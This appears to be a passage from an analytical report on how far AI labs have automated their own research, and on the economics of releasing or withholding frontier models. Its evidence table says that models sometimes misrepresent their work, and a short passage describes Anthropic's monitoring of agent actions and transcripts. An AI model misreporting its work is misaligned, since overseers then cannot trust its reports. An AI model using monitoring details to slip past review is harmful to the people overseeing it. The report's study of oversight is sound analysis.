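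Anthropic argues that research is largely a chain of such next-step decisions, which makes the test relevant to whether a model could run an investigation by itself. This argument is reasonable for debugging but applies less well to choosing a project, because a model could make every next-step decision correctly while pursuing something that wasn't worth doing. Chan and colleagues report that models can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, but this is also a choice among ideas somebody has already had.

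### Counting agent labour at OpenAI

OpenAI has mostly measured how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, total agent running time had been less than total human working time.

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, though Kahn described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. eWeek calculates that it equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, added up across agents that may run at the same time, including subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task. Ten agents that each spend an hour failing at the same problem add ten hours to the total. The figure could also understate the agents' work, since an agent can do in an hour some things that take a person a day. Agent-hours can't be converted into human hours,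 so the figure doesn't show what fraction of the research is done by agents.

Spending is a little more informative. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's agent use rose from modest amounts at the start of the year to more than $600 a day by mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, so OpenAI is using agents on a scale comparable to a payroll. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures suggest that agents are useful to staff, although staff have little reason to economise when they don't personally pay for them.

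Researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, which would mean more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI says posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and that to its knowledge the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This evidence is probably less biased than most, because researchers don't post in a support channel to make the company's AI look good or bad. But it covers only one part of their job, fixing broken research infrastructure.

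OpenAI measured success with an automated classifier, which sorted tasks by how long a person would need and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may inflate the rates because vague or difficult tasks seem especially likely to be left out. People also often had to step in on longer tasks, so many of the successes there were joint work.

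Research and infrastructure code dominated the output of OpenAI's agents in January, according to the company's breakdown by type of work. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. The breakdown is biased against planning because it counts tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's own description of who does the planning is better evidence. According to the company, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

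### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

A more direct approach is to list every task in building a model and ask who does each one. Marina Favaro and P. Wright tried this in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader rated the result on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, the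 AI "leads" and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5. The share that Claude led was under 1% in February, according to Anthropic, and 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues.

The rise from 1% to 26% in five months was sudden partly because of how the measure works. A type of task counts for nothing until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. If many types of task were just below AL4 in the spring, a moderate improvement in the models could have raised many of them to that level at once. More than 90% of the work is now at collaboration or above, so another moderate improvement could do the same again. The 26% could therefore double quickly without a dramatic change in the models, but it could also stay where it is if the remaining tasks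 turn out to need people.

The share also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work. Choosing the design of the next model might be a single task, while fixing failed jobs might be thousands, and no obvious weighting makes them comparable. When Claude makes a type of work easier, people have it do more of that work, which can raise Claude's share even if people's own work hasn't changed. Claude also did both the investigating and the grading. The measurement still has some value, and repeating it in the same way every few months would reveal a trend. But the remaining three-quarters of the work includes the decisions that direct the rest, so 26% doesn't mean that Claude is a quarter of the way to building its successor.

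Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, too many for people to watch, so human supervision mostly means setting the goal and looking at the results. Monitoring software checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of those decisions. Other software looks through finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. People look at far more than 50 transcripts in total, because the staff who set agents to work also see the results.

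### From faster staff to faster progress

None of these numbers measures how much sooner the next model arrives or how much better it is, which is what matters most for recursive self-improvement. The best attempt to estimate that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

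METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

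A lab could speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If both central estimates are right, AI's help adds about 70% to the old pace (80% of the extra 0.9). That's a big effect for a research organisation, but it is far below the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold rise in output that staff reported.

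The range is wide enough to include a fairly small speed-up, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where models improve most easily. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check how METR reached its estimate. But METR had no product to sell, and it measured the models rather than asking people how productive they feel, so its estimate deserves more weight than the staff poll.

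METR's autumn estimate also bears on a dispute about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the gain meant staff working four times as fast, ten times as much would mean 40 times as fast, and Redwood thought that would produce much more than a doubling. It guessed that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. METR's estimate fits Redwood's guess better, unless the gain from AI grew enormously in the intervening months or METR credited AI with too much.

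### The evidence at each stage

The table below uses Epoch AI's six phases of research. The evidence is strongest where models write code or work towards a fixed score, and weakest where people choose which research is worth doing.

| Phase | What models do now | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide what to work on | Suggest next steps within a session. High-level planning is a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write. | Weak. Anthropic's next-step test covers small choices and relies on a Claude judge. Counting tokens understates planning. |
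| Design ideas and experiments | Propose hypotheses and design whole experiments when people supply the problem and the score. | Fair for problems with a clear score, from the weak-to-strong project. Poor for other problems, and that result didn't transfer cleanly to production models. |
| Build code and datasets | Write more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. | Good on who writes the code. Weak on how much the extra code is worth. |
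| Run training and tests | Fix infrastructure, monitor runs and make training code faster. | Good for speed on fixed tasks. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is a measured gain in real training, but it dates from 2025. |
| Analyse results | Trace faults and review code, with frequent human help on longer tasks. | Mixed. Success rates are rising, but automated judges assign them, and models sometimes misrepresent their work. |
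| Communicate findings | Draft papers, one of which passed peer review at a workshop. | Thin. The workshop paper was an early proof of concept, and it doesn't measure everyday work inside a lab. |

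## What pushes developers to release their best models?

If models speed up research as much as METR estimates, a lab gives up an advantage when it lets rivals use its best one. But it also needs to pay for chips, persuade investors and keep customers who could go elsewhere. In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues asked researchers how labs would weigh these considerations. The answers are more useful for the reasons they give for releasing or withholding models than as a forecast of what labs will do.

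### What the researchers expected

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier lab, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer defined the systems as able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", then asked whether organisations would deploy models that significantly speed up research, or keep them internal. Some models already on sale probably meet that definition, though participants may have had something stronger in mind.

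The sample wasn't random, and Claude sorted the answers about deployment into categories. Field grouped the reasons without a second reader, so it's unclear whether someone else would have grouped them the same way.

Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. This doesn't quite match their answers about what labs would do with a model capable of AI research. The ten who expected internal use and the six who gave mixed answers add up to only 16. But the 17 also includes those who expected governments to reserve models, and someone can expect labs to reserve more models without expecting them to keep the best one forever.

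Financial pressure came up as a reason for release in ten transcripts, government intervention in seven, a company's business model and culture in six, the value that outside customers can create in four, and the difficulty of keeping secrets in three. These counts include everyone who raised a reason, even if they thought other reasons would outweigh it. Ten people brought up money, but only four expected public release. Reasons for withholding also came up often, and the most common was competitive advantage, in 12 transcripts.

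Government pressure is mostly a reason for labs not to keep a model secret. One frontier-lab researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid" a lab that kept such a model to itself, and others expected reporting rules, outside evaluations or mandatory access for agencies. A lab could meet all of these requirements without selling the model to anyone. Holding a model back also may not protect a lab's lead for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries.

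### Bills and investors

A frontier lab must commit to buying computing power years before it knows what it will earn. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $518 billion of such commitments and largely couldn't cancel them. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts the figure in Anthropic's share-offering prospectus at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and other counts are higher. Even the Huxiu figure averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would only just cover the average commitment, before salaries.

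Anthropic billed 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, so its income depends on how much customers use its models from month to month. Revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 45% between the second and third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. It also mentions problems with data retention in Claude Fable and a possible seasonal dip. With so many possible causes, we can't tell from one quarter how much rivals' models contributed, but we can see that a lab's growth can slow quickly.

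Investors are paying for sales that haven't happened yet. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Markets had been volatile for weeks as investors wondered whether valuations had risen too far, and Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, describes the sale as a test of how they felt about AI. Anthropic had expected $70 to $78 a share and got $83. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares jumped on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price would be hard to justify if Anthropic stopped releasing better products.

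When Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever lab went public first would have an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Revenue from today's model therefore helps pay for training the next one both directly and by persuading investors to contribute more.

This doesn't mean Anthropic has to sell every model as soon as it's ready. It had about $131 billion in cash before the share sale, enough to cover roughly two years of those commitments at their average rate. In the first half of 2026, its operations also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

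Anthropic's shareholders can't order it to release a model. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Financial pressure probably makes it much harder for Anthropic to hold a model back for a long time than for a few months.

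Investors may not want every model released. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", at the core of the business plan, and as claiming that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Shareholders who accept that would want Anthropic to keep enough computing power for research. They would still want revenue, but they might prefer that the company sell a good product now and keep a better model for internal use.

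### Rivals

Competition adds to the pressure because a lab that withholds its model can't stop rivals from selling a similar one. Suppose three labs have models of similar quality. None loses customers to the others if all three hold back, but once one releases its model, the other two lose sales. The lab that most needs revenue can therefore force the others to release theirs, even if all three would rather wait.

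This argument is strongest when the labs are close together. A lab that is well ahead only has to release something slightly better than its rivals' products to keep its customers. It can use a much stronger model in-house and release a weaker one, distilled or otherwise, whenever a competitor gets close.

A shortage of computing power weakens the pressure further. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Epoch AI researchers' estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the supply that the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold. If customers want more tokens than all the labs together can provide, an older model may still sell out. But supply and demand are hard to compare directly, and the estimate predates the slowdown in Anthropic's growth.

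### Customers, feedback and staff

A lab knows a lot about building AI but much less about insurance, drug trials or tax law. Customers who know those fields can find uses for a model that its developer would not think of, and they pay for access while they look for those uses. A frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they have much less expertise in every field except AI.

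Anthropic's accounts fit this description. According to Huxiu, more than 11,900 customers each pay it over $100,000, and its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. They presumably found more work for Claude as it improved. Some of them may have only been trying Claude on a small scale a year ago, which would make the percentage especially large.

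Customers also give the developer feedback. Anthropic built its test of research judgement from its own researchers' sessions, so it can learn where Claude goes wrong in AI research without any customers. It can't learn much about legal or medical work that way. Field and colleagues don't include user feedback in their list of reasons, and a lab can get a lot of it by releasing a weaker model. But when only the best model can attempt a kind of work, the lab gets no feedback on that work until people outside can use that model.

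Hiring and prestige are harder to assess as reasons to release. People want to work at the lab with the best models, and Field and colleagues mention a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures against secrecy. But a lab can boast without releasing anything. For example, Google DeepMind announced its AI co-mathematician in May 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as unreleased. A withheld model might even help a lab recruit, because joining the company would be the only way to use it.

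Staff can push a lab to release a model or to withhold it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Such employees might object to keeping a model secret or to releasing a dangerous one.

### Why a lead loses value

A model loses value while its developer holds it back, because other developers catch up. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models since January with the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, in April 2026. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, five months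 earlier.

Suppose an open model of similar quality appears four months after a closed one goes on sale. If the open model would have arrived on the same date anyway, a lab that delays its release by two months loses half the time in which its product has no free equivalent. If the open model's developers learn from the closed one, by distilling it or by seeing what is possible, the delay slows them too, and the lab loses much less of that time. Epoch AI measures the gap from public releases, so we can't tell from its figure which case applies.

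The price of a given capability also falls quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, the price of the same capability would fall by about 57% in four months. A lab that waits that long to release a model loses the chance to charge the early price, though it doesn't lose 57% of its profit, because its own costs fall too.

Four months is an average over many benchmarks, and the lag varies:

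- In yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points further ahead.
- On a test that uses photos of furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looks at results on WeirdML, another benchmark, and finds that it took more than a year for an open model to replicate GPT-4's ability.

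When Epoch AI measured the lag in October 2025, it was slightly shorter, about three months, so open models aren't steadily closing the gap on that index. They may still be taking more business from closed labs, because customers don't need the best model for every job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. A four-month lag loses a closed lab more revenue once open models are good enough for paid work.

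Anthropic also said in June 2026 that many other AI companies might have models in the class of Claude Mythos within six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That is longer than Epoch AI's average, but a lab that plans to sell a model still can't wait years to do it.

### Publishing the weights

Most of these pressures favour selling access rather than publishing weights. A lab that sells access earns money each time somebody uses the model. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model and undercut its price. The lab still gains users, goodwill and outside improvements, but it loses much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

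Publishing a model's weights makes more sense for a developer that is behind. Its model wouldn't sell for the highest price anyway, and a free alternative limits what the leaders can charge. Epoch AI's data roughly fit this pattern. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, publish their weights and remain behind the best closed models. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but sells access to Gemini. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but didn't publish its weights.

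Developers also change their policies. In 2025, some researchers told Field and colleagues that Meta's open-source culture might lead it to behave differently from OpenAI. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, without publishing its weights. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models and kept others closed. A company that publishes weights while catching up may stop when it has something more valuable to sell, so its past openness is weak evidence about what it will do with a model that can automate research.

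Open models still put pressure on closed labs by giving customers an alternative. 22V Research (2026), writing for investors, calls open-source models "the elephant in the room" because they could slow the growth of closed labs. A closed lab can respond by cutting prices or by releasing a better model, but only the second response brings its best work to the public.

### Is research the most valuable use?

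In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy. If they are right, labs have a reason to release their best models, because reserving them for research would mean giving up the larger market.

US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded research contributed around 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together contributed about 0.4, or about a fifth of the growth. Most of the rest came from better equipment, better management and learning on the job. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies don't capture most of the benefit of their own research, because other companies learn from it.

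AI research might be an exception, since better AI could do more AI research. Erdil and Barnett replied that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, adding more of one input eventually stops helping. If research effort and computing power start out equally important, unlimited effort on a fixed stock of chips can raise research output by a factor of at most 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ). Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but they cited 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would make the limit about fivefold.

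Finally, they argued that research is hard to automate completely. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling samples, using laboratory equipment and directing long studies. They thought that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it would already be doing most other jobs.

Sales figures since then support Erdil and Barnett's claim about the size of the market for ordinary work. Their argument about the order of automation looks weaker for AI research, which happens mostly on computers. They also wrote that partial automation of research hadn't produced a dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is evidence that it can produce at least a moderate one. Even if the speedup were limited to fivefold, it could still bring a huge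 commercial advantage.

The main reply is that labs shouldn't weigh research against ordinary work as if it were just another product, because research raises the value of everything they sell later. If Anthropic gave up a full quarter's revenue of $17 billion to put all its chips on research, and revenue otherwise stayed at $68 billion a year, the research would have to raise revenue by 5% for five years to break even. If rivals matched the improvement after four months, it would have to raise revenue by 75% during those months. The reply is therefore weaker the faster competitors can copy the improvement.

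A lab can capture more of the benefit from its research by keeping an improved model private, because rivals learn something from a model it sells. This complicates Erdil and Barnett's point that others capture most of the benefit from research. Their figures come from an economy in which companies mostly sell what they invent, so the figures may understate what private research is worth to a lab.

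The argument for broad automation also doesn't require a lab to release everything. If skill at research can be separated from skill at ordinary office work, a lab could sell a model that does office work well and keep a model that is better at research for itself. Separating the two may be hard in practice, because many customers also want the coding and long-term planning that make a model good at research.

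### The safety case for gradual release

Some people favour release for safety reasons. If developers release models often, and each is only a little more capable than the last, people can find the faults while the damage is likely to be small. Schools, employers, regulators and network defenders can adjust gradually. If a lab worked in private for two years and then released the result, they would have to adjust all at once. If it never released the result, they might not know they needed to adjust.

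Field and colleagues' interviewees worried about both problems. In seventeen transcripts, they expressed the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A researcher at a nonprofit called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". This concern is a good reason to want release, but it doesn't put commercial pressure on a lab. It affects what a lab does only if the lab's leaders share it or a government acts on it.

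Gradual release also works only if the public model is close to the one inside the lab. If it is a year behind, people are preparing for a model the lab has already surpassed. Steady product launches could even give them false confidence by making progress look slower than it is.

The main objection is that a released model can do harm before anyone has adapted to it. Criminals can use a new hacking ability the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need months to repair its systems. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to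 $2.3 billion. Many violations are probably much less serious than a cyberattack, but the estimate shows how much prohibited use a developer can fail to screen out in advance.

A limited release to defenders avoids some of this risk. In June 2026, Anthropic extended its security programme to about 150 more organisations, including ones in power, water and healthcare. This gives them time to prepare, but the public learns less about the model. The case for gradual release depends on being able to correct a mistake before the next step, so it is much weaker for published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

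## When is a model worth more to its developer kept than sold?

A lab that keeps a model to itself gives up what customers would have paid for it, so it has a commercial reason to do this only if the model is worth more in-house. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 thought this would be true of a model that speeds up AI research. Twelve of the 25 transcripts mention the competitive advantage of keeping such a model, since selling it helps rivals build theirs. Ten mention limited computing power, since a chip that is serving customers can't run a research agent at the same time. Six mention the security risk that outsiders might misuse, reverse-engineer or distil the model.

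These reasons can lead to different decisions. A shortage of chips is a reason to serve fewer customers, but not to give them a worse model. Fear of copying is a reason to keep the model from outsiders even when chips are idle. The competitive argument depends on who is buying. Selling access to a law firm that uses the model to check contracts doesn't help a rival lab train anything, but a lab that sells access to the public can't easily keep its rivals from buying too.

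One interviewee, who used to work at a frontier lab, said that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries. Labs still serve customers, which they would have little reason to do if that were true of every chip, so the ratio is either wrong or true only of some chips. It probably describes the first chips a lab gives to its research agents much better than the last.

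### Dividing the chips

A small example with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing capacity, and customers will pay $10 million a year to use each unit. The first unit used for research is worth $200 million a year, the second $100 million, and the *n*th $200 million divided by *n*. Each further unit is worth less because the lab does its most promising research first.

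The lab should keep adding units to research until the next one would earn as much from customers. This happens at the 20th unit, which is worth $10 million either way, so the lab sells the other 80. Now suppose that each unit it sells also does it $2 million of harm by helping rivals. A sale is then worth only $8 million, and the lab keeps 25 units. The general rule is that it keeps capacity until

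value of one more unit in research = sale price − harm from helping rivals.

The lab would keep all 100 units only if the harm reached $8 million for each $10 million sale, or if research became four times as valuable while the harm stayed at $2 million. Otherwise, it would sell some units and keep the rest.

The research value of running more copies of a model probably falls steeply at some point. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier labs employ thousands. Well before the number reached 20 million, many of the AI researchers would be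 duplicating each other's ideas or waiting to run experiments.

The rule also assumes that harm grows with each sale, which is doubtful when the harm comes from copying. If someone can distil a model from a few thousand of its answers, the first sales do most of the harm. That harm affects whether the lab should sell the model at all, but not how many chips it should keep if it does sell. In the example, 80 units bring in $800 million from customers but would be worth only about $320 million in research, so the lab would do better by selling nothing only if the harm from copying exceeded about $480 million a year.

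### What a heavy user costs

At OpenAI, a heavy user's agents cost about $1.75 million a year at list prices, or more than $7,000 a day. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run them.

The list price is OpenAI's true cost only if all its chips are busy and it would otherwise have sold that capacity to customers at full price. In that case, the heavy user's agents have to produce at least $1.75 million of research value a year to be worth running, in addition to the value that justifies the researcher's salary. If selling the tokens would have done harm equal to a fifth of their price, the agents have to produce only $1.4 million.

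The true cost is lower if the chips would otherwise have been idle, for instance at night, when it is little more than the cost of electricity. It is also lower if big customers get discounts, or if OpenAI would have to cut its prices to sell more. It is higher if customers are queuing for capacity at the list price, because the chips are then worth more than that price. Safety checks also add to the cost. Mink reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot. If that applied to the heavy user's agents but not to customers' use, the threshold would rise to $2.1 million.

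Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the heavy users meet that threshold. At the interviewee's ratio of ten to one, their $1.75 million of computing would be worth $17.5 million, which is easily enough. But the lab's decision depends on the value of the last tokens a researcher uses, not the average value. The first $600 a day, about what the median researcher uses, might be extremely valuable, while the next $6,400 pays for many agents retrying the same problem.

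OpenAI's own choices are some evidence that using models internally is highly valuable. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). OpenAI presumably wouldn't have allowed this if the chips had been more useful elsewhere in research. But it didn't publish the share itself, which could still be small if it started out tiny. The figure also leaves out the chips that serve customers, so it can't show whether research is taking capacity away from sales.

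### Selling the smaller model

A lab can decide how to use its chips separately from whether to sell its best model, because it can sell a distilled version instead. Suppose the distilled model sells for half as much per token but produces three times as many tokens on the same chips. A unit of capacity then earns $15 million instead of $10 million, if enough customers want the distilled model. Even before counting the harm from helping rivals, the lab can have reason to keep the big model for research, because it is an expensive way to answer ordinary questions.

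Outsiders can distil the smaller model too, but they get a weaker copy. Some interviewees also expected labs to sell versions with certain abilities restricted.

Keeping the big model and selling the small one stops working when competitors offer something much better. If customers will pay less than a third as much per token for the small model as for the big one, selling the big one earns more per chip.

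*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has much the same release pattern. A fictional American lab called OpenBrain uses its strongest systems for its own research and releases smaller models to the public, such as Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and about a tenth of the price. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises the better-known part of the scenario, in which AI systems inside the lab improve themselves until they reach superintelligence in just a few years. The release pattern doesn't depend on that part, because a lab whose best model gave its research only a modest boost could still find that the smaller one was the better product.

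A better model doesn't necessarily lead a lab to keep more for research, either. In the example, if a new model doubled both the value of research and the price customers would pay, the lab would still keep 20 units. It would keep more only if models became useful for AI research faster than for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen, because software can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, while much other valuable work is hard to check. Models that were brilliant at optimising algorithms but only slightly better at everything else would be worth far more to a lab than to its customers.

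### Does the research gain compound?

Research that a lab keeps for itself today is worth more than its immediate results suggest if it also makes later research faster. Stix and colleagues think this could create a "winner takes all" dynamic. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the first lab to automate them can use its lead to get further ahead. Stix and colleagues expect labs to cut back on outside releases as a result.

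Whether the gain feeds on itself depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Chan and colleagues start from a standard formula in the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement in *A* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is software quality, such as how much a lab can do with a given amount of computing, and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The return *r* is λ divided by β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

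Suppose models do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and nothing else limits progress. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). When *r* is above 1, λ is bigger than β and each improvement speeds up the next. When *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

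In the simplest case, λ is 1 and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the one before if *r* is 1.5, and 1.19 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The table shows the results for a first doubling of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take from recent estimates of how fast software is making training more efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for four doublings (16-fold) | Time for eight doublings (256-fold) |
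| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 13 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 71 months |

The difference is large by the eighth doubling but fairly small by the fourth. Even with *r* at 0.8, where progress eventually fizzles out, the lab's chips could run 16 times as many AI researchers after two years. A lab deciding whether to hold a model back for six months only needs to know whether the next doubling or two would be worth having, not whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

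The value of *r* matters much more for a lab's lead. If two labs follow the same path four months apart, the leader's software starts out about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. By the time the leader has completed four doublings, that ratio has grown to about 3.1 if *r* is 1.5, or shrunk to about 1.4 if *r* is 0.8. "Winner takes all" is therefore a reasonable description only if *r* stays above 1 for a while and the rival can't copy the leader's work.

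### How good are the estimates of *r*?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report the paper's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three areas. But the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

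Averaging across the three areas, Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. They calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last and that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

The simple formula behind the table doesn't reproduce this. With *r* at 1.39 and λ at 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So *r* shows whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 is also rather strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If they are right, the estimate of a year and a half is probably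 too short even if *r* is correct.

The historical data have other problems, which Chan and colleagues discuss frankly:

- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.
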